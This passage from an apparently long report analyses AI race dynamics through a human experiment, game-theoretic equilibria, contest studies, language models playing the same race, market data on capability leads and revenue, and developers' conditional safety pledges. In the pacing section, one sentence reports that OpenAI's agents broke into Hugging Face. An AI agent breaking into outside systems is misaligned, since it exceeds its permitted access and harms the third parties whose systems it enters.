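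A winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who was unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race faced none.

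Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict how often they played unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups played unsafely 56 percent of the time. The experiment would very likely have detected a large difference between the groups, but it was too small to detect a slight one.

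Participants in the 10 percent group were unsafe 64 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. In a simple comparison, its rate differs significantly from each other group's. But 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. These differences in behavior are no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex, risk attitudes and the influence of paired players on each other.

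### Did falling behind make people unsafe?

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their best-known findings, about rivals' moves and falling behind, come from this exploratory search, so they need to be confirmed with new data.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. Among participants who had just played safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. The ratio falls to 1.3, and is no longer quite statistically significant, in an analysis that allows for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others throughout. The link also doesn't prove that people were reacting to their rivals. If one player often plays unsafe and the rival copies them, the rival's last move will help predict that player's next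 one even if the player ignores it. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe these results as associations.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe move, which is consistent with the idea that people who fall behind take more risks. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis excludes each person's first move. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimates imply the opposite pattern, in which each extra step of lead was associated with roughly 20 percent higher odds of another unsafe move. That may only mean that people who often make unsafe moves tend to be ahead.

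The rules also gave trailing players a financial reason to be unsafe, because losers faced no risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always unsafe. A player who is also always unsafe ties and can expect 6.8 points, while one who is always safe gets 5.4. A player who is safe once and unsafe afterward gets 16.6, because finishing half a step behind gives up the prize but avoids any setback. A trailing player can therefore choose to be unsafe to earn more points, even without any fear of falling behind.

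### What Nash equilibrium predicts

In the simplest benchmark, each player has only two plans, always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk is *p*, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Mutual safe play is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − *p*), which requires the risk *p* to be at least 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be at most 0.921. Below 0.515, only mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, both are equilibria, and above 0.921, only mutual safe play is.

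The 60 and 90 percent groups were both in the middle region, so equilibrium alone does not determine how either should have played. At 60 percent, a player should be safe only if the chance that the rival is safe exceeds 68 percent. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough, so a participant choosing between these two plans should have been safe unless almost certain that the rival would be unsafe.

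Fernández Domingos and Han also allow two conditional plans, which start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's previous move. Always being safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this earns the rival about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players are always safe. When all four plans are available and the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, the only equilibria without randomised choices have both players unsafe in every round. At 90 percent, the only such equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy each other, so neither is ever unsafe.

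Real participants could use any plan, and this last outcome is not an equilibrium of the game they played. Against a rival who starts safe and copies, a player can play safe for four rounds, unsafe in the fifth and safe afterwards. If the race ends in the fifth round, the player wins outright. If it continues, the rival catches up and they tie. At 90 percent, this plan earns about 61 points on average, 2 more than mutual safety. The experiment therefore contradicts the four-plan benchmark, but nobody has shown how players would behave in a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

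### Does imitation fit better?

When selection is strong, the imitation model makes nearly the same predictions as the four-plan equilibrium. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that the imitation model predicts unsafe play at rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent for the three levels of risk. Both approaches predict that unsafe play will fall sharply as risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but participants' behaviour did not change between those two levels.

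Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by making imitation weak and noisy. In the best-fitting version, β is 0.01 and players switch to a random strategy 5 percent of the time. A strategy that earns 50 points more, half the prize, is then copied in 62 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent by chance. If choices were completely random, the four plans would be equally common and half of all moves would be unsafe. Adding noise therefore moves the predictions of 99, 98 and 2 percent towards 50, closer to the observed 64, 56 and 56. The researchers also chose the four plans after seeing how people played. However, the model predicted a clearer effect at low risk before the 10 percent group took part.

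A fair comparison would give the equilibrium model some noise too. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, does this. Players choose better options more often, but not always, and each player's choices take account of everyone else's mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

e<sup>λ × expected payoff</sup>.

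As *S Equilibrium* (2023) explains, λ = 0 means random choice, and the choices approach a Nash equilibrium as λ grows.

The table compares the predicted percentages of unsafe moves. In the last two rows, the predictions for the other groups use the value of λ that reproduces the 10 percent group (about 0.011 with two plans and 0.012 with four).

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
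| Participants | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Nash equilibrium, two plans | 100 | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 |
| Nash equilibrium, four plans | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitation, strong selection | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| Quantal response, two plans | 64 | 52 | 43 |
| Quantal response, four plans | 64 | 52 | 45 |

With one adjustable number, λ, quantal response comes far closer to the observed behavior than any noise-free prediction, though it still misses the 90 percent group by 11 points or more. The two-plan version could not reach 56 percent unsafe play in that group at any value of λ. In a quantal response equilibrium, people are unsafe more than half the time only if being unsafe has the higher expected payoff, and in the 90 percent group that is true only against a rival who is unsafe over 97 percent of the time.

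Fernández Domingos and Han report that their fitted imitation model captures the small difference between the two riskier groups, so it may fit somewhat better than a noisy equilibrium, but it can also be adjusted in more ways. Until someone fits both models to the same data and tests them on new participants, the experiment gives little reason to prefer imitation. Its results are still good grounds for distrusting any model of the race in which players respond precisely to payoffs.

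### Overspending in contests

Experiments on simpler contests point the same way. In the most common design, *n* players each spend money to win a prize *V*, and a player's chance of winning is their share of total spending. This is the contest function that Jensen and colleagues use for performance. In the Nash equilibrium, each player spends

*V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*².

With two players and a prize of $8, each player spends $2 in equilibrium. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 contest experiments and found that people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent, and in some experiments participants lost money on average.

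The excess grows with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim and others that Sheremeta describes, it was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine.

| | Two players | Four players | Nine players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's spending in equilibrium | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| Each player's actual spending | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Everyone's actual spending together | 65% | 121% | 293% |

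In equilibrium, players reduce their effort as the field grows, because each has less chance of winning, but the people in the experiment hardly reduced theirs. In Polborn's model, and in the version of Gan's model with a fixed hazard per developer, each developer can become more careful as competitors join. If real decision-makers don't reduce their effort in this way, those models understate the danger of a crowded field.

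Mistakes are one explanation for overspending, and Sheremeta tested it by changing how much money people had available. Four players competed for a prize of 120, so the equilibrium was 22.5 each. Someone choosing at random would spend 30 on average with a limit of 60, and 20 with a limit of 40. Participants spent 29.3 and 21.0 on average. Quantal response predicts this pattern, including the underspending when budgets are small. But both averages are so close to random choice that they are weak evidence that people were responding to payoffs. Sheremeta also cautions that people with more money may be willing to spend more of it. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Chowdhury and Moffatt's comment on Sheremeta's survey, reanalyzes the 30 studies. Its results support quantal response, but they also support a pattern that quantal response does not predict, in which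 overspending falls again when budgets are large.

Some people also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more had also tended to spend more on the real prize earlier. A model that includes only money would leave out this motive, though the definition of a payoff allows for it.

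People do not overspend in every kind of competition. Sheremeta notes that average effort is usually close to the equilibrium in rank-order tournaments, where each player's output depends on effort plus luck and the highest output wins. In a later review, Sheremeta adds that most predictions about the direction of change, such as how spending responds to a larger prize, are also correct in contests. Equilibrium models may therefore predict the direction of a policy's effect more reliably than how hard people will compete.

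In contests with more than one stage, people sometimes overspend and sometimes give up. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players could bid in two stages, and about 10 percent of the time their total bid exceeded the value of the prize, so they lost money even if they won. They may have kept bidding because they didn't want to waste what they had spent in the first stage. Bids of zero were also more common than the equilibrium predicts, which suggests that some players became discouraged. Participants in the AI race experiment could not drop out to save money, so it could not show whether falling behind would lead some developers to quit.

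In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with no fixed end and several prizes. In theory, a small change in the rules could decide whether competition lasted or one side became an entrenched leader. Participants' strategies were much less sensitive to the rules, and most of the races drifted towards an entrenched leader. A version of Markov perfect equilibrium with quantal response, which allows for mistakes, matched their behaviour well. The boundaries between racing and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model might similarly become less sharp if developers make mistakes.

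### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. They tested two small OpenAI models, three Google Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56 percent for people.

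The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows percentages of unsafe play by the five models for which Pham and colleagues give a full breakdown.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

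Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall unsafe rate was 33 percent, so it must have been mostly safe at 60 percent too. This fits the two-plan equilibrium if players choose mutual safety whenever it is available. But a simpler rule would produce the same behaviour, so games between copies can't separate the two explanations. If both copies are bound to act alike, a player could compare only mutual safety and mutual unsafe play. Mutual safety is worth more once the risk passes about 13 percent, so that player would also be unsafe at 10 percent and safe at 60 and 90.

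A model and people can play very differently even when their averages are similar, so a few hundred runs of one model are a poor substitute for a few hundred people. GPT-5.4-nano's rate is almost the same as people's, but a rival's last move is by far the best predictor of what people do next and only a weak predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano does. When Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves into eleven patterns, people's games fell into all eleven and Claude Opus 5's fell into just two.

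### Did the models understand the game?

Pham and colleagues argue that a model's moves reveal little about strategy unless the model can follow the game, so they gave one model a test of 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly in only 37 percent of cases and updated it correctly after a move in 22 percent. It calculated expected payoffs, which a player needs to weigh a setback against the prize, correctly in 17 percent.

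This is a useful warning, but the test covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. How well those seven understand the game remains unknown, and the larger ones may follow it much better. Qwen's rate of unsafe play also varied from zero to about a third when the researchers presented the same game through different stories.

Instructions mattered even more. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing had a certain appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk attitudes were almost unrelated to unsafe play. The comparison is loose, since the description given to a model is closer to an order than to a personal trait, but it suggests that a model's moves reflect the prompt as much as the incentives.

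### Races of three to five models

As in the longer race that Han and colleagues modelled, adding players makes safety harder to sustain, because a lone unsafe player takes the whole prize. If each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, universal safety is an equilibrium only when the maximum risk exceeds 51.5 percent with two players, about 69 percent with three, 78 with four and 83 with five.

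Pham and colleagues tested these larger races only with the two OpenAI models and found that adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, which left little room for an increase.

These results are weak evidence against the theory. Each combination of model, group size and risk had only ten races, and there were no matching races with two players. The number of players also changed the payoffs within each round. When everyone is safe, each player gets 1 point per round with two players, a third of a point with three, nothing with four, and −0.2 with five. A model that reacted to these payoffs, or to the longer prompt that describes more rivals, could change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to competition for the prize.

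### From players to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. But their experiment can't show that competition made people act less safely, because every participant had one rival and the same competitive rules, and only the maximum risk varied. Testing the effect of competition would require another group with a weaker contest, such as a smaller prize for winning, or with no rival at all. The language-model study can't isolate this effect either, because its comparison of group sizes changes too much at once.

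Neither study includes a shared hazard. A setback hurts only a winner or a tied player, so a player who is far behind loses nothing by playing unsafely. A trailing developer that neglects safety could still cause an accident, and a catastrophic accident would destroy everyone's payoffs. The experiment would be closer to the models of catastrophe if each player's unsafe moves added to a single risk of wiping out both players' earnings, whoever wins. Trailing players would then have to consider the danger they create.

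The players also knew the exact size of the risk, while AI developers disagree widely about it. The players were anonymous individuals who could not talk to each other and played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. A company has a board, lawyers and a public reputation, and it can negotiate with its rivals or ask a government to bind them. These differences could make companies more or less careful than the players, and neither experiment shows which.

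## How much being first has paid

Most race models assume a large prize for whichever developer arrives first, and their results depend heavily on its size. In Gan's main scenario with three developers, a month's delay must reduce the hazard by 8.3 percent to be worthwhile. The same formula would require only 1.2 percent if the prize were worth a tenth of each developer's ordinary business instead of three times that business. Developers have been selling frontier models for several years, so market data can show what being first has been worth so far.

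### Winner-take-all, shared and temporary prizes

A winner-take-all prize goes to one developer, and the others get nothing from then on. When a prize is shared, several developers earn money at the same time, and the better ones earn more. A temporary prize goes to the leader only until a rival catches up. A prize can be both shared and temporary, for instance if the leader earns somewhat more than its rivals for a few months.

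Armstrong's race is winner-take-all, while Fudenberg and Koh's developers share the market. Gan's model combines the two kinds of prize.

| Prize | Lead in capability | Revenue | Price of a given capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Stays with one developer | Grows for one developer and shrinks for the rest | Stays high, because nobody else can supply it |
| Shared | May or may not change hands | Grows for several developers at once | Depends on how similar their products are |
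| Temporary | Changes hands often | Moves with the lead | Falls when rivals catch up |

These predictions are for a prize that developers are already winning. A prize that nobody has reached yet would not show up in sales.

### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Half of those leads lasted less than about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

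These figures are for individual models, and developers have kept the lead for longer. o1 took the lead from OpenAI's own o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. In Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from June 10 to November 18, 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it, and again from December 11, 2025 until the data end in June 2026. OpenAI therefore had three leads of at least five months in less than two years.

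Some of these leads were tiny. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 161.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The uncertainty range for each score is more than 10 points wide. Epoch AI counts any difference as a lead and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by only four months on average between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The test for the four-month figure is lenient: an open model has caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released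 eight and a half months apart.

The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and because the leading companies don't always release their best systems. In another comparison by Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

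A shrinking lead for the top model doesn't show that the market is no longer winner-take-all. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that it does, if the top model's edge over the rest has fallen from 26 to 6 percent. But the ECI has no natural zero, so a percentage edge on it means little. Even a small edge can win everything if all customers choose the best model, as in a contest function where the strongest player almost always wins. Sales data are needed to tell whether customers behave like that.

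### What customers have paid

There is less evidence on prices than on leads. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes "aggressive price cuts" by OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 at half the price of two of its other models. These cuts are a sign of price competition, but they do not measure how fast the price of a fixed capability is falling, because the cheaper model may also be less capable.

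In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, says the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models is existential and that some open models are just as good. Once an open model matches an older closed one, any cloud company can sell access to the open model, which limits what the closed model's developer can charge.

Revenue is the clearest evidence so far against a winner-take-all market. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI.

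| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Annualised revenue, October 2026 | Near $50 billion | About $81 billion |

These figures may all be unaudited. OpenAI's revenue and loss figures come from unnamed people who knew what the company had told investors. Anthropic disclosed its results before listing its shares, but part-year figures are usually unaudited. According to The Straits Times, the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The annualised figures project recent sales over a full year and are not money already earned. Anthropic's annualised figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

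The accounting differences would have to be very large to change the overall pattern. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year Anthropic overtook it, and in the third quarter the two companies grew at almost the same rate. Anthropic may have taken some sales from OpenAI, but OpenAI still grew, which fits a model in which developers share the prize.

Leading in capability didn't bring the most revenue either. OpenAI had the top score on Epoch's index throughout the second quarter of 2026, but the reported growth rates imply that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $11.5 billion and OpenAI's roughly $7 billion. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to data Axios reported from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

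A general index may be the wrong way to identify the leader, though. PYMNTS cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes Anthropic's rise partly to its coding tool, Claude Code. Being first at coding, which businesses pay a lot for, may have been worth more than having the highest average score.

### Can a short lead win lasting customers?

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to 12 months but switching products remains difficult. Claude Code, which has 54 percent of business spending on AI coding according to the note, is built into customers' software pipelines and compliance procedures, so replacing it involves more than changing the underlying model. If this is right, a temporary lead in capability can bring lasting market share, and being first matters more than Epoch's record implies.

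The figures in Anthropic's prospectus are consistent with this but don't establish it. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. But AI spending was growing quickly everywhere, and the figure doesn't show how many customers would leave for a better or cheaper product. OpenAI's experience suggests some caution, since it lost its lead within a year of having a three-to-one advantage in revenue.

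Payoffs in the race models are also closer to profit than to revenue. Together the two companies had an operating loss of about $11.5 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $27 billion. Anthropic reported an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs, but neither company made an operating profit that quarter. Both have continued to spend heavily, expecting to earn more later.

### The prize may lie in the future

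Investors share that expectation. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the market valued the company at about $2 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors nevertheless doubt whether future returns will justify the cost of the infrastructure.

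These valuations can't show whether investors expect the two companies to share a large market or one company to win all of it. If investors thought that one company would end up worth $3.25 trillion and the other nothing, and gave Anthropic a 62 percent chance of winning, they would pay the same prices today, leaving aside discounting and risk aversion.

The most important argument that a future prize could be winner-take-all is that a developer with better AI can use it to build the next generation sooner, and then use that generation to speed up work on the one after it. If this feedback is strong enough, rivals might never close a lead of a few months.

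Feedback does not automatically lengthen a lead measured in months. Suppose two developers have the same resources, one is four months behind, and neither learns from the other. The follower reaches every stage four months after the leader, however strong the feedback is. But the same four months produce a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If capability on some measure doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader can use that advantage to take the follower's customers or computing power, or otherwise stop its work.

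Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, so a one-month lead now amounts to nearly twice as many points as before. Epoch links this acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, not to AI systems doing the research.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stayed the same. Their basic condition is

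*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> × *e*<sub>3</sub> > 1.

Here *e*<sub>1</sub> is the percentage by which discoveries speed up when existing algorithms are 1 percent better. It is below 1 if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, as has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The other two terms describe the feedback through AI. Algorithms that are 1 percent better make AI *e*<sub>3</sub> percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discoveries by *e*<sub>2</sub> percent. For example, if *e*<sub>1</sub> is 0.4 and *e*<sub>3</sub> is 0.5, *e*<sub>2</sub> must be above 1.2.

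Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch's index and calculate that the condition holds if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent. They call this a rough calculation and think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

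A gain of 9 percent per point could still matter a lot in a race. Compounded over 8 points, the average gap between closed and open models, it would make the leader's research about twice as productive. A gain of 15 percent per point would make it about three times as productive. These figures overstate the leader's advantage when rivals can use its released models in their own work, so the models a developer keeps to itself probably matter most.

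The 9 percent estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and faster engineering doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Epoch AI has some outside evidence from OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. On about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors added code that would have taken very high effort. A year later, the share was about 8 percent. This evidence also measures software engineering, and it covers only one product. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish more direct measures, such as how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

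Several things could weaken the feedback. AI may be unable to do some parts of research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and those parts would then limit how fast research can go. Computing power for experiments could also run short, which would give the advantage to the developer with the most chips, even if its models were slightly behind. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at the work customers pay for. A developer could then have a large lead in research without winning the commercial rewards.

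Strong feedback may not favour the leader if developers learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying for the group even when it is not for any single member. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements of the same size at the developer that made it and 0.2 at each of two rivals. A developer working alone would see its progress fade out, because 0.7 is less than 1. Across all three developers, each improvement leads to 1.1 more (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2), so progress accelerates. A leader that cut itself off to protect its secrets would lose that acceleration.

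### What sales can and cannot test

The market data support models in which developers share the payoffs and a lead in capability lasts months. They are a better fit for Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that developers can gain from advancing together than for a race in which the loser gets nothing. They also support Han and colleagues' criticism, in their 2026 paper on social physics, that existing game-theoretic models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and arms races. Han and colleagues point out that open and proprietary AI models can coexist by specialising in different fields, prices and uses.

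Han and colleagues also write that AI development often shows winner-takes-most dynamics, in which successful developers gain large advantages over the rest. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't enough to test this, because they cover only two of the most successful companies. A test would also need the revenue of developers that fell behind or gave up.

Sales also cannot test models such as Armstrong's, in which the prize comes from building the first AI powerful enough to end the race. Nobody has built such a system, so the final lead could still last even though leads have been short for four years. A growing gap in months between the leader and its closest rivals, counting unreleased models, would be an early warning of a lasting lead. Open models lagged slightly further behind in 2026, but this is weak evidence at best, because Epoch measured only released models, and over only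 five months.

Developers act on the prize they expect. If a developer believes the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead, its payoffs are those of a winner-take-all race, even if every lead so far has been temporary.

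## How AI developers have responded to one another

Outsiders can observe some of how a developer behaves towards its rivals, though not what prize it expects. If racing is a dominant strategy, we would expect no developer to slow down alone, though each may ask for rules that bind everyone. If restraint benefits a developer only when its rivals show it too, developers should offer to slow down on that condition and match one another's slowdowns. If the risks fall mostly on the developer that creates them, a developer should pause after its own accidents while its rivals carry on. And if customers, employees and governments affect how well a developer does, developers should change course when these groups press them to.

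### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for dangerous models. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

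In Polborn's model, the overall risk depends only on the least restrained developer, so OpenAI could often loosen its safeguards without increasing that risk. In Gan's model, the developers' hazards add up, so loosening its safeguards would almost always increase the overall risk.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic explains the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least protected developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine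 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. So it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had taken advantage of its restraint. Players in a stag hunt likewise give up on the stag if they merely expect others to do so.

An appendix to the policy sets out Anthropic's remaining commitments. It covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

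| What Anthropic has strong or clear evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
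| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix containing Anthropic's promises to delay. The promise to delay when far ahead resembles Armstrong's model, in which a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger. The promise to delay alongside close rivals requires evidence about all of them, so a single careless rival releases Anthropic from it, as in a stag hunt with many developers. The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, the case that most race models cover. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

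### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, a condition that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had set at Davos in January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a pledge "that never has to be kept", since some rival will always refuse. A report summarised by Fudan University defends this kind of condition, arguing that a developer that paused alone would fall behind without making AI much safer, so developers in several countries should pause together and let others verify that they have.

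Employees took up the idea in July, in an open letter that called for preparations to "pace the frontier". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how the debate over the letter became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 19, Siegler thought the race seemed to be under a caution flag, although the developers had no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). He also mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a proposal by Hassabis, which other AI leaders had endorsed, for an industry body to test them.

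Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

- Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the plan's evaluators. A developer willing to slow down only if others do would make the same choice, because evaluators would delay it little, while slowing down alone could make it lose a lead.

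Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American control of advanced AI.

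At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators.

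OpenAI has since kept at least part of its promise. By mid-November it had announced evaluators that Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded". Later that month it published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other developers to do the same, so that the industry could measure its pace. If they agreed and published promptly, each could notice a rival speeding up before the rival released anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that would make secret racing less worthwhile. But the figures would also show how close developers were to one another, and in Armstrong's model that knowledge leads them to cut safety.

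AI developers have matched each other's steps to make their conduct easier to see, but these steps alone do not slow any of them down.

### Who has slowed down

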